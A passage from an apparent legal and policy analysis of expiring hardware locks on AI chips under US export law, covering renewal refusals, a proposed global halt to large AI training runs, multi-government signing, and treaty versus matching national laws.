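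The purpose also limits the valid reasons for refusing a renewal. Officials would have reason to refuse if a chip had disappeared or its owner was secretly serving the Chinese military, but not because a Norwegian company had bought a rival's software. A well-written rule would therefore list the grounds for refusal and require renewal in all other cases. The model rule has no such list, so BIS could refuse a renewal for almost any reason.

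#### A general halt to AI training

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a much broader use for locks, because they worry that developers could lose control of a very powerful AI system. Their "Compute Pause Button" would temporarily halt anyone's AI training above a certain amount of computation. They give 10²⁵ operations as an example of an initial ceiling. The proposal combines technical measures, including expiring authorisations and caps on the number of operations, with legal ones, including export controls and limits on chip production.

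BIS could make a partial case for this under ECRA. The statute's aims include preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. When BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory in 2024, it argued that advanced AI could help non-experts develop such weapons and support powerful cyberattacks. A president could also declare preventing an AI catastrophe a goal of US foreign policy.

An export rule would stop only foreigners. American companies could keep training models on most of the world's computing power while a laboratory in Munich had to stop. If the danger comes from the models themselves, it makes little sense to exempt the country where companies train most of the largest ones. Foreign governments would suspect that the real aim was commercial, and a court might too. A halt that included American companies would need a new act of Congress.

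The 30-day lock is also a crude way to stop training. If officials refused all renewals from a certain day and expiry dates were spread evenly, half of the locked chips would stop within 15 days and the rest by day 30. Hospitals and banks that only used existing models would lose the use of their chips, as would AI laboratories. Stopping only the large training runs would require tamper-proof meters, which do not yet exist.

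#### Renewals that need several governments

Allies might accept a lock more readily if the United States could not operate it alone. Each authorisation could require digital signatures from several governments. Aarne and Petrie warn that a bloc of countries that made the processor enforcing operating licences could use hidden flaws in it to restrict another bloc's chips. One of their remedies is to put two security processors in each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. They suggest that this might raise the overhead from, say, 5% to 10%.

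ECRA gives its powers to the president and the commerce secretary. It encourages cooperation with other countries on export controls but does not authorise foreign governments to make American licensing decisions. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit held that a federal agency generally may not delegate its decisions to outsiders unless Congress allows it. The court accepted that an agency may make its own permission conditional on another body's approval if the two decisions are reasonably connected.

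The legal position therefore depends on the voting rule. If every government had to sign, the United States would keep its veto, and BIS could argue that the allies' signatures were merely a condition of its own permission. If four signatures out of five were enough, the allies could keep a chip running even if the United States refused to sign. That would be much closer to delegation and would almost certainly need a statute.

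The legally safer arrangement is less reliable. Suppose five governments each independently fail to sign 1% of the monthly renewals because of a dispute, a holiday or a broken server. If all five must sign, a data centre has about a 45% chance of at least one interruption in a year (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). If four signatures are enough, the chance falls to about 1%. Aarne and Petrie consider both consensus and supermajorities for approving changes to the rules that chips enforce, as well as extending existing rules when governments disagree. An equivalent for renewals would be a grace period, but one long enough to outlast a diplomatic dispute would also give smugglers more time.

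### A treaty or matching national laws

If Norway agreed to the model rule, the United States would not have to justify regulating a Norwegian data centre. A treaty could provide that agreement and also cover chips in the United States, installed chips and owners who never resell. Ansari describes Belfield's proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", which is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite that treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as precedents.

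Even with a treaty, the United States would need domestic law. The president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and Congress usually has to pass a separate act before it imposes duties on companies. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and the following year it passed an implementing act that applies to chemical companies inside the country and provides for international inspections of their plants. A chip treaty would need a similar act for data centres and chip designers.

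Its members would also need a design they all trusted. In Aarne and Petrie's plan, an international body would set the standard, watch production and test finished devices. They suggest detailed tests on about one device in a thousand. If someone tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With 100 compromised devices, the chance would be less than 10%. Random testing is therefore much more likely to detect a large secret cluster than a small one.

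Ansari warns that chip production may spread to more countries while engineers are still developing locks and meters, which would make a treaty harder to enforce. Governments could negotiate now and start with inspections and registers, but could not honestly promise a secure lock by a fixed date.

Matching national laws would be quicker. Taiwan could require its foundries to make only locked processors, Norway could require its data centres to use them, and the United States could pass its own chip standards act. Each government would regulate companies on its own territory, so none would have to rely on the disputed claim that the United States has authority over a chip in Norway because it was made with American etching tools. The countries could also recognise one another's authorisations. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty countries coordinate controls on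 arms and sensitive technology, similarly agree on lists that each country applies under its own law.

The weakness is that any parliament could repeal its law, and a country that stayed out could attract buyers who wanted unlocked chips. BIS could still use the direct product rule against those buyers by refusing licences for shipments to countries without an equivalent law.

The better basis depends on the purpose. Matching laws suit a rule against diversion to China, because China would hardly sign a treaty to keep chips away from itself, and the countries that make the chips could act without China. A general halt to training would need China's agreement, since Chinese companies have their own chips and factories and would otherwise keep training.
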